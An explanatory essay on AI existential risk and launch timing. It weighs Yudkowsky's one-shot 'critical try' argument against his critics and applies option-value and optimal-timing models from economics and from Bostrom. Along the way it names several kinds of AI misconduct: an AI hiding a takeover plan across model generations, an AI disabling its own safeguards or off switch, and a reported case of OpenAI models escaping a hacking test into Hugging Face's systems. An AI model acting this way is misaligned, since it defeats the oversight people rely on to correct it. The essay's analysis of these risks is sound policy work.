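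Developers could try to provoke, in the laboratory, the problems that would otherwise appear late. They would have to predict all of the lethal ones, reproduce them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system. Yudkowsky suggests this may be hard.

He and Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which separates the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Their online supplement compares the problem to deciding whether to make a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would not be a good test, because Bob would know the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out.

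Yudkowsky's most recent version of the argument, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), relies on cases from engineering and war. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve and built up during the eleven-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks the step from today's AI to superintelligence is far bigger than the step from a NASA test chamber to space.

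Yudkowsky's other main case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. France could survive losing many battles, and it had learned from the previous war, but it had no second chance to place its defences when Germany came through the Ardennes in 1940. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times and still get only one chance to survive as a business. Yudkowsky uses these cases to answer people who say that developers will make many small attempts. He argues that a project can recover from many failures along the way and still fail as a whole in a way that can't be undone.

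#### How much can weaker systems teach?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several claims in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that tend to get mixed up. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, but this applies to any action that might cause one, and it isn't worrying if the chance is tiny. Similarly, someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second try if it contains a deadly poison, but that is very unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. Carlsmith thinks the real concern is that developers may be unable to do this with AI, and that this concern needs its own argument.

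In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier says she thinks the book fails to show why there would be only one attempt. She argues that if AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". A response, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), objects that people may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over the world and fails, but they won't gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

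Collier answered in the comments that it isn't clear every misaligned superintelligence could take over. She thinks there is a wide range of ability in which AIs would outperform human experts but still couldn't defeat humanity by themselves, partly because things like biological experiments take time. She also said she doesn't think gradual progress guarantees safety. She would have agreed with the book if it had argued only that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

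The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar argument in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He expects a long series of increasingly capable models, with visible failures that grow in size. If the series ends in disaster, he thinks humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all". He finds it very unlikely that an AI would behave perfectly for generations of models while hiding a plan to take over, especially when it still fails at other tasks.

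At least one conspicuous failure has happened since then, when OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and got into Hugging Face's systems. This supports Barak's prediction that people will see warnings, but it doesn't show that the fixes they make in response will work on an AI that could take over. A commenter replying to Barak pointed out that developers can improve their monitoring after every failure they catch, but the final test comes only when an AI can take over, and they can't repeat it.

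Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker AI systems, and his critics mostly accept that some failures would be final. They disagree about how much of what developers learn will carry over to stronger systems. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), puts the risk of AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40%. He asks how anyone can be confident that all the work people might do, including with help from advanced AIs, won't be enough.

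We can't use historical cases to estimate how likely a single attempt at AI is to fail, because the answer depends on which cases people choose. The moon landing succeeded, while the Mars Observer mission failed. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 post noted that Germany had only one chance to get past the Maginot Line, and its plan worked. The cases do show that a single attempt is dangerous when conditions are new.

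In a comment on the same post, the safety researcher Sam Marks describes a process that closely matches the retry formula. In his account, each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and the process repeats until either the catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can manage the problem from then on. Marks believes that preparation with weaker AIs can substantially lower the overall risk. With s = 0.2, lowering q from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the chance of ruin before success from 20% to about 5%. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that q is much higher than 0.05 and that this preparation would barely change it, and neither has a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

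#### Can developers avoid a critical try?

Developers might also try to make sure that no single failure is final. Carlsmith thinks they should aim never to build an AI that could kill or disempower everyone by itself. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one AI, which becomes harder if an AI can rapidly improve or copy itself. This may also require other powerful AIs, since a defence without superintelligence might not stop a superintelligent hacker, for example. But if the AIs on both sides could cooperate, they might be able to take over together, and the first time they could do so would be another kind of critical try.

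Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes concentrating on safeguards that let developers notice and correct a misaligned early AGI, even if they don't know how to build an aligned one reliably. Such safeguards turn some of the failures counted in q into ordinary ones, after which the developer can try again.

People can recover from a failure only if the safeguards for correcting it still work. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery. As Yudkowsky recounts, the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. A misaligned AI might deliberately disable its safeguards.

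## Is it worth waiting to learn more before an irreversible step?

A delay can be worthwhile even if the developer does nothing to make its system safer. If a year of waiting reveals whether the system is dangerous, the developer can launch a safe one and leave a dangerous one switched off. The gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more is called *option value*. Economists worked out the idea in the 1970s while studying land use.

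### Forests and highways

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. They considered a planner who must decide whether to develop wild land. The planner can preserve the land this year and still build on it next year, but can't turn it back into wilderness after building on it.

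If people will know more next year about how much they value the wilderness, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The planner should therefore subtract something for that lost chance from the net benefits of building, in addition to the expected damage. This is true even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about average outcomes.

Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result when he examined plans for a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often, which he called the "irreversibility effect". Averages are enough for a planner who must build now or never, but they leave out what a planner who can decide later might learn in the meantime.

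Companies face the same problem when they build factories. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* points out that a firm usually can't recover the money it invests, but it can often wait for news about prices and costs before investing.

### A launch that can wait a year

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI is dangerous. Launching a safe system is worth +100 and launching a dangerous one is worth −500, in some unit of utility. The expected value of launching now is

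0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

If the only alternative is never to launch, which is worth 0, the developer should launch. But suppose it can also wait a year. The delay reduces the gain from a safe system to 90, and by the end of the year the developer will know whether the system is dangerous. It will launch only if the system is safe, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81

Waiting is worth about twice as much on average as launching now. The delay loses 9 on average, from a 90% chance of losing 10, but the information avoids an average loss of 50, from a 10% chance of losing 500. The difference, 41, is the option value.

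*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two measures of this kind of gain. Environmental economists usually calculate the *quasi-option value*, which here is 50, the value of the information to a developer that has already decided to wait. Economists who study business investment use an option value that also subtracts the 9 lost by waiting, so the net benefit of the delay is 41 rather than 50.

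The developer should launch without waiting if the chance of danger is below about 2%, because launching now gains an extra 10 if the system is safe and loses 500 if it isn't. When a system is almost certainly safe, even perfect information isn't worth giving up a tenth of the benefits.

Waiting also loses its advantage if the developer can undo a dangerous launch with little loss. If it would notice the danger at once and could withdraw the system with a total loss of 20, including any damage done, launching now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, compared with 81 for waiting. Launching now is better whenever that total loss is below 90.

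A developer may not know whether it can undo a launch. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the effects fade by themselves and whether people could reverse them. Suppose the loss is 20 if withdrawing a dangerous system works and the full 500 if it fails. Launching now then beats waiting only if the developer is at least 85% sure that withdrawal will work. That much confidence would be hard to justify if the AI might disable its own off switch.

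### What the test has to find

It's unrealistic to assume that a year of work would reveal every danger. Suppose instead that the developer spends the year on a test that catches a fraction d of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm. The developer launches any system that passes. Waiting is then worth

81 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 500 = 31 + 50d

Waiting is worth more than the 40 from launching now if d is above 0.18. So a test that misses four out of five dangerous systems (d = 0.2) would still justify the delay, but only narrowly. If d is zero, waiting is worth 31, because the developer takes the same risk a year later for a smaller reward. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same general point that delay gains nothing if people can't learn more by waiting.

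False alarms would reduce the value of waiting less than one might expect. If the test caught every dangerous system but also rejected half of the safe ones, waiting would still be worth 40.5. Above all, the developer needs a test that doesn't pass dangerous systems.

A larger possible loss makes the developer more demanding. If launching a dangerous system were worth −5,000, launching now would have an expected value of −410, and the real alternative to testing would be to give up the project. A system that passed the test would then be worth launching only if the test caught more than about 84% of dangerous ones. At stakes like these, a weak test isn't a reason to go ahead, even though it's better than no test. (Bostrom has built a more detailed model of when to launch with repeated safety tests.)

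In these sums, the developer also abandons a system once it finds the danger. If it could repair the system and launch it later for a gain of 80, waiting with a perfect test would be worth 81 + 0.1 × 80 = 89. Many delays would reveal problems and give people time to fix them, so waiting may be worth more than the value of the information alone.

### When better information favours less caution

Whether people should be more careful when they expect to learn more depends on the decision, as Larry Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. He compared people who face the same uncertainty today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision. He counted one source of information as better than another if nobody would ever be worse off using it instead of the other.

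The intuition is correct for an all-or-nothing step that nobody can reverse. If waiting is the right choice with a poor source of information, it is also right with a better one. Someone who has already taken the step can't use the information, so improving the source raises only the value of waiting. The launch example fits this case, since a better test never makes launching now more attractive.

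Epstein found the same pattern for a planner who can pave any share of some farmland now and more of it later, but can't turn the highways back into farms. The planner should pave less now if better information is coming. The result changes for a person deciding how much to save. Spending is also irreversible, and the person will learn more about investment returns before the next savings decision. That is a reason to save more, to have more money to invest well. But better investment decisions will also make the person richer on average, which is a reason to spend more now.

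Which effect is larger depends on *relative risk aversion*, a measure of how quickly extra money loses value as someone gets richer. In Epstein's example, better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1 and reduces saving if it is above 1. At exactly 1, where utility is the logarithm of money, better information has no effect on saving.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a similar condition for substances that may turn out to be harmful, such as greenhouse gases. In their model, people benefit from using a substance today, but the eventual damage depends on how much has built up. Scientists will learn more about the damage before people decide how much to use next. Gollier and his coauthors asked whether people should use less now because that research is coming.

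They may want to use more, because they will be able to cut back if the news is bad. Against that, their future use will depend on what the scientists find, which makes the future less predictable, and cautious people prepare for an unpredictable future by holding back today. Economists call the strength of this second motive *prudence*. If v is the utility of consumption, absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence are

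A = −v″ / v′ and P = −v‴ / v″

Gollier and colleagues showed that the prospect of better information leads to less use today only if absolute prudence (P) is more than twice absolute risk aversion (A). With constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption x, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds when γ is below 1. Nobody has settled whether γ is below 1, and the econometric estimates that Gollier and colleagues mention range from 0.1 to 100.

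They also calculated what happens when people can't remove the substance faster than it decays naturally. With γ = 0.5, better information then cut first-period use from 10 to less than 2. When people could remove the substance, it cut use from 10 to 4, so irreversibility strengthened the case for caution. With γ = 2, the two effects worked against each other, and better information sometimes increased first-period use.

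These exceptions may not be common. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that better information favours flexibility more often than economists had recognised, though it finds that the effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. The exceptions don't affect a developer choosing whether to launch a single system it can't recall. They matter more when people choose a quantity, such as how many companies should use an AI this year.

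#### Waiting can be irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that acting and abstaining can both be irreversible, so a rule against irreversible steps may not tell people what to do. Gollier and colleagues cite an example from the economist Charles Kolstad. If a country builds expensive pollution controls and then learns that the pollution does little harm, it can't quickly recover the money. Expecting to learn more could then be a reason to build fewer controls now.

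A developer that waits may likewise lose its funding or staff and never launch. In the example with a perfect test, waiting is worth 81 if the project survives the year, so it beats launching now as long as the chance of losing the project is below about 51%. Waiting still has option value, but Sunstein's point means that the calculation has to include whatever each option would permanently destroy.

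### Adopting a technology while society learns

The developer in the example makes a single decision about one system. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology such as AI. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't go back, and the damage there continues.

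Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will ever come. If it is coming, it arrives at a constant *hazard rate* λ, the chance per year that it happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. If μ is the probability they assign to a disaster ever happening, then while nothing goes wrong

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the worked example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ of 5% a year, so the average wait is 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Under the best policy, adoption starts slowly in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, then speeds up and spreads to the others as confidence grows.

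Full adoption is very slow in their example, taking about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The example assumes that the old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the affected sectors can't switch back, and the yearly damage is between one and five times what a sector produces.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach the surprising result that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage from misuse in a sector would exceed the benefits. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. When the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement leads to faster adoption.

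The figure of 40 to 60 years also depends on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so that waiting forgoes almost no benefit in the early years. If the new technology started out 50% better and improved by 2.6% a year, then under the same formula about an eighth of the sectors would switch immediately and all of them within 29 years. The example therefore supports adopting in stages more than it supports any particular schedule.

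Humanity can also recover from a disaster in this model, because people survive it and many sectors return to the old technology. The model measures damage in the same units as output and assumes risk neutrality, and Acemoglu and Lensman note that this may be wrong for existential risk. They also find that companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with sector-specific taxes, or by keeping the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until people are more confident that it is safe.

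### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. But Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that some harms appear only when people use AI in the real world. For example, a laboratory test of a social media algorithm might show no immediate harm but miss how the algorithm changes people's behavior over time.

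Gans models this with two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to use an AI, from nowhere (0) to everywhere (1). If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the chosen level of use, so the planner learns nothing without using the AI.

Suppose that using the AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 21% chance of harm, which would subtract 5 per period. A planner who ignored learning would reject the AI, because 1 − 0.21 × 5 = −0.05. But if people can stop using it, a planner who counts the second period at 90% of its value should use it everywhere immediately. The first period loses 0.05 on average, and there is a 79% chance that the AI proves safe and brings another benefit of 1. The expected total is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.66.

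If people can't stop using the AI once they have started, using it everywhere is worth −0.095. Using it at about 47% of full scale is worth +0.12, because the planner has a fair chance of finding the harm while they can still avoid more than half of the possible use. In this model, a pessimistic planner who would otherwise reject the AI may therefore use some of it to learn. An optimistic planner who would otherwise use it everywhere may hold back, for the same reason as the planner with the wild land.

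In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier similarly found that the usual argument for waiting to release genetically modified organisms may disappear if only an irreversible release can produce the information.

A trial on people can still harm them, so it is a poor way to learn if there is any alternative. With the same numbers, a laboratory test that caught about 22% of harmful AIs would be worth as much as the trial at 47% of full scale, and nobody would have to use the AI in the first period. Gans recommends looking for ways to improve such tests because they may be the least harmful way to learn. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in which a regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the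 AI or must withdraw it.

Gans's argument works best for harms that people can survive and notice. He is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he distinguishes from catastrophic risks. If the harm is extinction, there is no second period in which to apply the lesson. Limited use could still help if weaker or less widespread systems failed in similar but smaller ways, but Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether they would.

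### A speed limit on technology

Developers learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits*, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026), combines the two in one model. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, through development or deployment. Scaling up can reveal dangers, but the firm can never scale back down. Waiting can also reveal dangers, but it postpones the benefits. Some side effects may become visible only after the firm has scaled up and time has passed.

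A regulator that wants to influence the firm but doesn't know what the firm will learn could tax the technology, cap it, or do both. Koh and Sanguanmoo study an *adaptive speed limit*, which is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap changes when the regulator learns something new, and the firm can choose any pace below the cap and pays no tax.

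#### Why the firm needs a limit

The firm in the model benefits disproportionately if the technology is good, or suffers less than society if it is bad. Suppose a launch is worth +100 to society if the technology is good and −500 if it is bad. Society should want the launch only if the chance of danger is below about 17%. A firm that gets the full +100 but bears only a tenth of the loss would launch at any chance of danger up to about 67%. So would a firm that bears the full loss but stands to gain 1,000. If the chance of danger is between 17% and 67%, the firm wants to launch and society should want it not to, even if they agree on the facts.

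This problem gets worse when news is only mildly good. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, describes a firm that grows more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. The firm may always be just confident enough to continue, even though society would want to stop if it had the same information. A fixed tax on each further step may not prevent this, but a hard cap does.

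The regulator has no reason to object if the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows. The firm has more to gain from speed than society does, or less to lose, so any reason good enough for the firm to hold back is good enough for society too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm has learned.

#### What the two theorems establish

According to the first theorem, no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. The worst case for each policy is the way of learning that would leave society worst off under that policy. The result still holds if the regulator is also unsure how much more the firm would gain, or how much less it would lose, than society.

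The proof starts with the case where the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, whatever the firm knows, society never does worse on average under the speed limit than under that plan.

The second theorem is that, among the policies with the best worst case under both kinds of uncertainty, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. This holds if the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Other policies can match the speed limit's worst case at the start, but the regulator may later have reason to replace them, for example because it has ruled out some of the possibilities it designed them to handle. A firm that expects the rules to change might also speed up or slow down to influence them.

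Both theorems depend on some strong assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad. If it is good, society always gains from more of it, and if it is bad, society always loses from more of it.
- The firm and the regulator start with the same beliefs, and the firm learns at least as much as the regulator afterwards.
- The regulator can observe how far the firm has scaled up, and can enforce the cap.
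- The firm is never more cautious than society. A cap could not make an overcautious firm go faster.

The model also has only one firm, so the theorems don't show what a regulator should do about competitors it can't control. They don't give a number for the limit either. A regulator with poor information would still set the best limit it could, but that limit might be much too strict or much too loose. Numerical ceilings on risk need a separate argument about how much danger is acceptable.

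Koh and Sanguanmoo add that in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 seems premature. People have since learned a lot from more powerful systems, they write, and those systems haven't caused significant harm. The lack of harm is some evidence that the danger at those levels was low, but it doesn't show that a pause would have been a mistake given what people knew in 2023. In the earlier example of a launch that can wait a year, nine out of ten developers that wait will learn that their system was safe all along, but waiting was still the better choice for all ten given what they knew when they decided.

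## Is delay itself an unrecoverable loss?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year. If a safe AI would have saved them, a year's delay is an unrecoverable loss for each of them, even though humanity as a whole can still launch the AI later.

Counting these deaths makes the decision closer for the lab that could spend a year cutting its risk of killing everyone from 2% to 1%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that cut would save 82 million lives on average. If a safe AI would have ended all death on the day it launched, 62 million people would die because of the delay. The lab should still wait, but only by a small margin. If the year's work would lower the risk only to 1.5%, it would save 41 million lives on average, and the lab should launch. No treatment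 could reach everyone on the first day, so the delay would actually cause fewer than 62 million deaths.

### Risky surgery

Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because someone who refuses to play walks away healthy. He prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table. Without the operation, the risk of dying on any one day is small, but the patient can expect to live only several more months. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

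His paper takes a *person-affecting view*, on which the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist anyway. On an *impersonal view*, the lives of possible future people count too. He left that analysis for later work.

The simplest version of his argument compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

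(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the right answer would come from (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33%.

A better life raises these limits further. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, the condition becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

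If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97% to 98.6% in the first case and from 33% to 67% in the second.

The 97% depends on everyone getting the longer life. A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. If one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and the rest for 40, the average would be 53.6 years, and the limit would drop to about 25%.

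The calculation also treats every outcome in which people survive as a success. Bostrom says that, on his assumptions, the tolerable chance of a *misaligned* superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. The calculation therefore doesn't count a permanent loss of human control as a loss if people stay alive and healthy. Another reader complained that the paper leaves out results worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient AI to hold everyone else in servitude permanently.

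### How long should the patient wait?

A patient who expects a better surgeon next year has a reason to postpone the operation, but may die before then. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of the same tradeoff for superintelligence.

Let m be the *background risk*, the chance per year of dying from other causes while the AI is not launched. Let p be the chance that the AI kills everyone if the developer launches it at time t. Safety work lowers this chance at a steady rate r from its starting level, p₀:

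p = p₀e^(−rt)

The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then

e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

The developer should choose the launch time that makes this as large as possible. Waiting slightly longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of r × p. But people who would have survived the launch, a share 1 − p, face the background risk for longer, which costs m × (1 − p). The gain and the cost are equal when r × p = m × (1 − p), or

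p = m / (m + r)

The developer should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once the risk reaches it. The starting risk doesn't change the level, but it does affect how long the risk takes to fall that far.

Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (r = 0.1). For a person with 40 years left on average, m is 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, so under the rule the developer should launch when the risk falls to 0.025 / 0.125 = 20%. If m instead covers only human extinction from other causes, at 0.1% a year, the developer should wait until the risk is about 1%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the wait is about 9 years in the first case and about 39 in the second.

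| Launch after | Chance that a person alive today survives the wait and the launch | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 64% | 79% |
| 39 years | 37% | 95% |

The two columns describe the same AI and safety research. A 39-year wait nearly doubles humanity's chance of survival compared with launching immediately, but most people alive today would die before the launch or because of it. Much of the ethical disagreement about delay is therefore a disagreement about m. People who think the deaths of existing people are what matters will set m to ordinary mortality, and people who think the survival of humanity matters most will set it to the much lower risk of extinction.

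#### A delay of ten million years

Bostrom is best known for the second position. He contrasts the new paper with work that takes the impersonal view, including his own *Astronomical Waste* (2003). *Astronomical Waste* found that even a very long delay in technology could be worth accepting if it lowered existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout, starting it 10 million years late loses 1% of its value, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. In 2003 he estimated that a one-point reduction in risk could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He also recognised that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry.

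This doesn't mean anyone should wait millions of years. In this example, a year's delay forfeits a billionth of the future. If that were the only loss from waiting and the risk kept falling by 10% a year from 50%, the best launch date would be about 177 years away, because almost no risk would remain by then. Much longer delays would make sense only if progress on safety were extremely slow.

The impersonal view can also favour a fairly early launch if the world is dangerous without superintelligence. With a background extinction risk of 1% a year, the best time to launch under the rule is when the AI's risk has fallen from 50% to 9%, which takes 17 years. That 1% must include only disasters from which humanity could never recover. One reader guessed that the yearly risk of nuclear annihilation and similar disasters was perhaps 1%, but thought that a nuclear war would set people back by centuries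 without ending the species. Most of that reader's 1% would then count only in the person-affecting calculation.

#### What the rule leaves out

Using 2.5% for ordinary yearly mortality also makes waiting look deadlier than it is. It gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but it applies the same risk at every age, so about 22% of the people alive today would die in the next ten years. At the current rate of 62 million deaths a year, the yearly risk is 0.76%, and the share dying in ten years would be nearer 8%. With m at 0.76%, the rule favors launching when the risk from launch reaches 7%, after almost 20 years. Mortality among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait from a starting launch risk of 50% would be between 9 and 20 years.

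The rule also simplifies by assuming that a launch either kills everyone or removes all further danger, that the developer knows the risk exactly, that nobody else can launch first, and that the risk falls at the same rate for as long as the developer waits. The last assumption may not hold because, as Gan's model showed, time adds safety only if people learn enough from it.

### Changing what people care about

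Bostrom uses almost the same rule, except that people who survive the launch live for 1,400 years on average and not forever. The risk at which to launch becomes

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, a developer should launch when it reaches about 19%, which means waiting 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%. If successful AI made people immortal instead of letting them live 1,400 years, this launch level would rise by less than one percentage point. If it added only 20 years to each life, the level would fall to 6.4%, and the wait would be about 19.5 years.

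The best launch date is earlier when safety progress is very slow or very fast than when it is moderate. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the developer should launch at once, because waiting a year would cut that risk by half a percentage point but add more than a percentage point of risk of death from other causes. With the same starting risk, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 3.9 years if it halves every year, because most of the safety work is then finished quickly.

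The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the answer changes as Bostrom adds other considerations. These are the best waits when the risk falls by 10% a year, with each row keeping the assumptions of the rows above it:

| Assumption added | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
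| Later years count for less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra life has diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The second row adds a *discount rate* of 3% a year for people who care less about what happens later. This changes the waits modestly, but it has a large effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. After discounting, 40 years of life are worth about 18 years now, and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The limit on acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. Someone who discounts the future at this rate should refuse a launch with a 50% risk if waiting would never make it safer.

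A better life after the launch is a reason to wait less, but only up to a point, because people can't enjoy it if the launch kills them. With the 3% discount rate, a 50% risk falling by 10% a year would justify waiting about three and a half years, however good that life might be.

The last row assumes that ten more years are worth more to someone who has 30 left than to someone who has 1,390. Bostrom sets relative risk aversion, the measure introduced earlier for money, at 0.26 for length of life, which he says is a typical value from health economics. A person with this value would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, as Bostrom thinks most people would. But they would accept if winning multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6, turning 40 years into a little over 100. Anyone who would refuse that bet too is more cautious than the last row assumes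 and should want to wait longer.

#### Different patients

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live for ten more years would do best with an immediate launch. Someone who expects to live for 70 more years would do best to wait almost 14 years, until the risk is 12.5%. Bostrom argues that people who are poor or ill also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because people with worse lives have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore prefer an earlier date than the average person would.

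He considers an opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would favour the young and lead to a much later launch. He rejects it because the AI would restore old people's health as well as lengthen their lives. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest of it in excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives even in hospital, but not how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to live longer.

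### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research might go faster when researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore separates the time spent building an AGI from a deliberate pause before its full deployment. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the pause, as researchers probe the system and use it in their research, followed by diminishing returns.

In one scenario, the AGI already exists. The risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% for another year, at 5% for five more years, and at 2% after that. The best pause is 0.3 years (3.6 months) if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends exactly when he assumed progress would slow, at the end of the first, second or third stage. When progress slows, the stopping rule allows a higher risk, so the developer launches. His finding that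 a short pause is often best therefore depends on his guess about how long rapid progress would last, for which he has no data.

If the developer can also build the system faster, doing so is often best in the model. If the AGI would otherwise arrive in five years and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works in the model because hurrying forfeits only the slow safety progress of the first five years and keeps the later burst of progress. If researchers needed those years to prepare the tools and methods for the pause, hurrying would forfeit more.

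#### What happens if people stop dying first

A medical breakthrough would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. A 50-year launch delay might then do existing people no more harm than a delay of under ten years would today. If mortality fell to the rate he expects after a successful launch, the best pause in the scenario above would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a 50% starting risk. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, it would be almost 15 years.

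Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called this a serious gap in a paper that models safety progress in such detail, because curing ageing without superintelligence would let existing people have both long lives and a safer launch. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but said progress so far had been slow. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

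#### Launching when the tests say so

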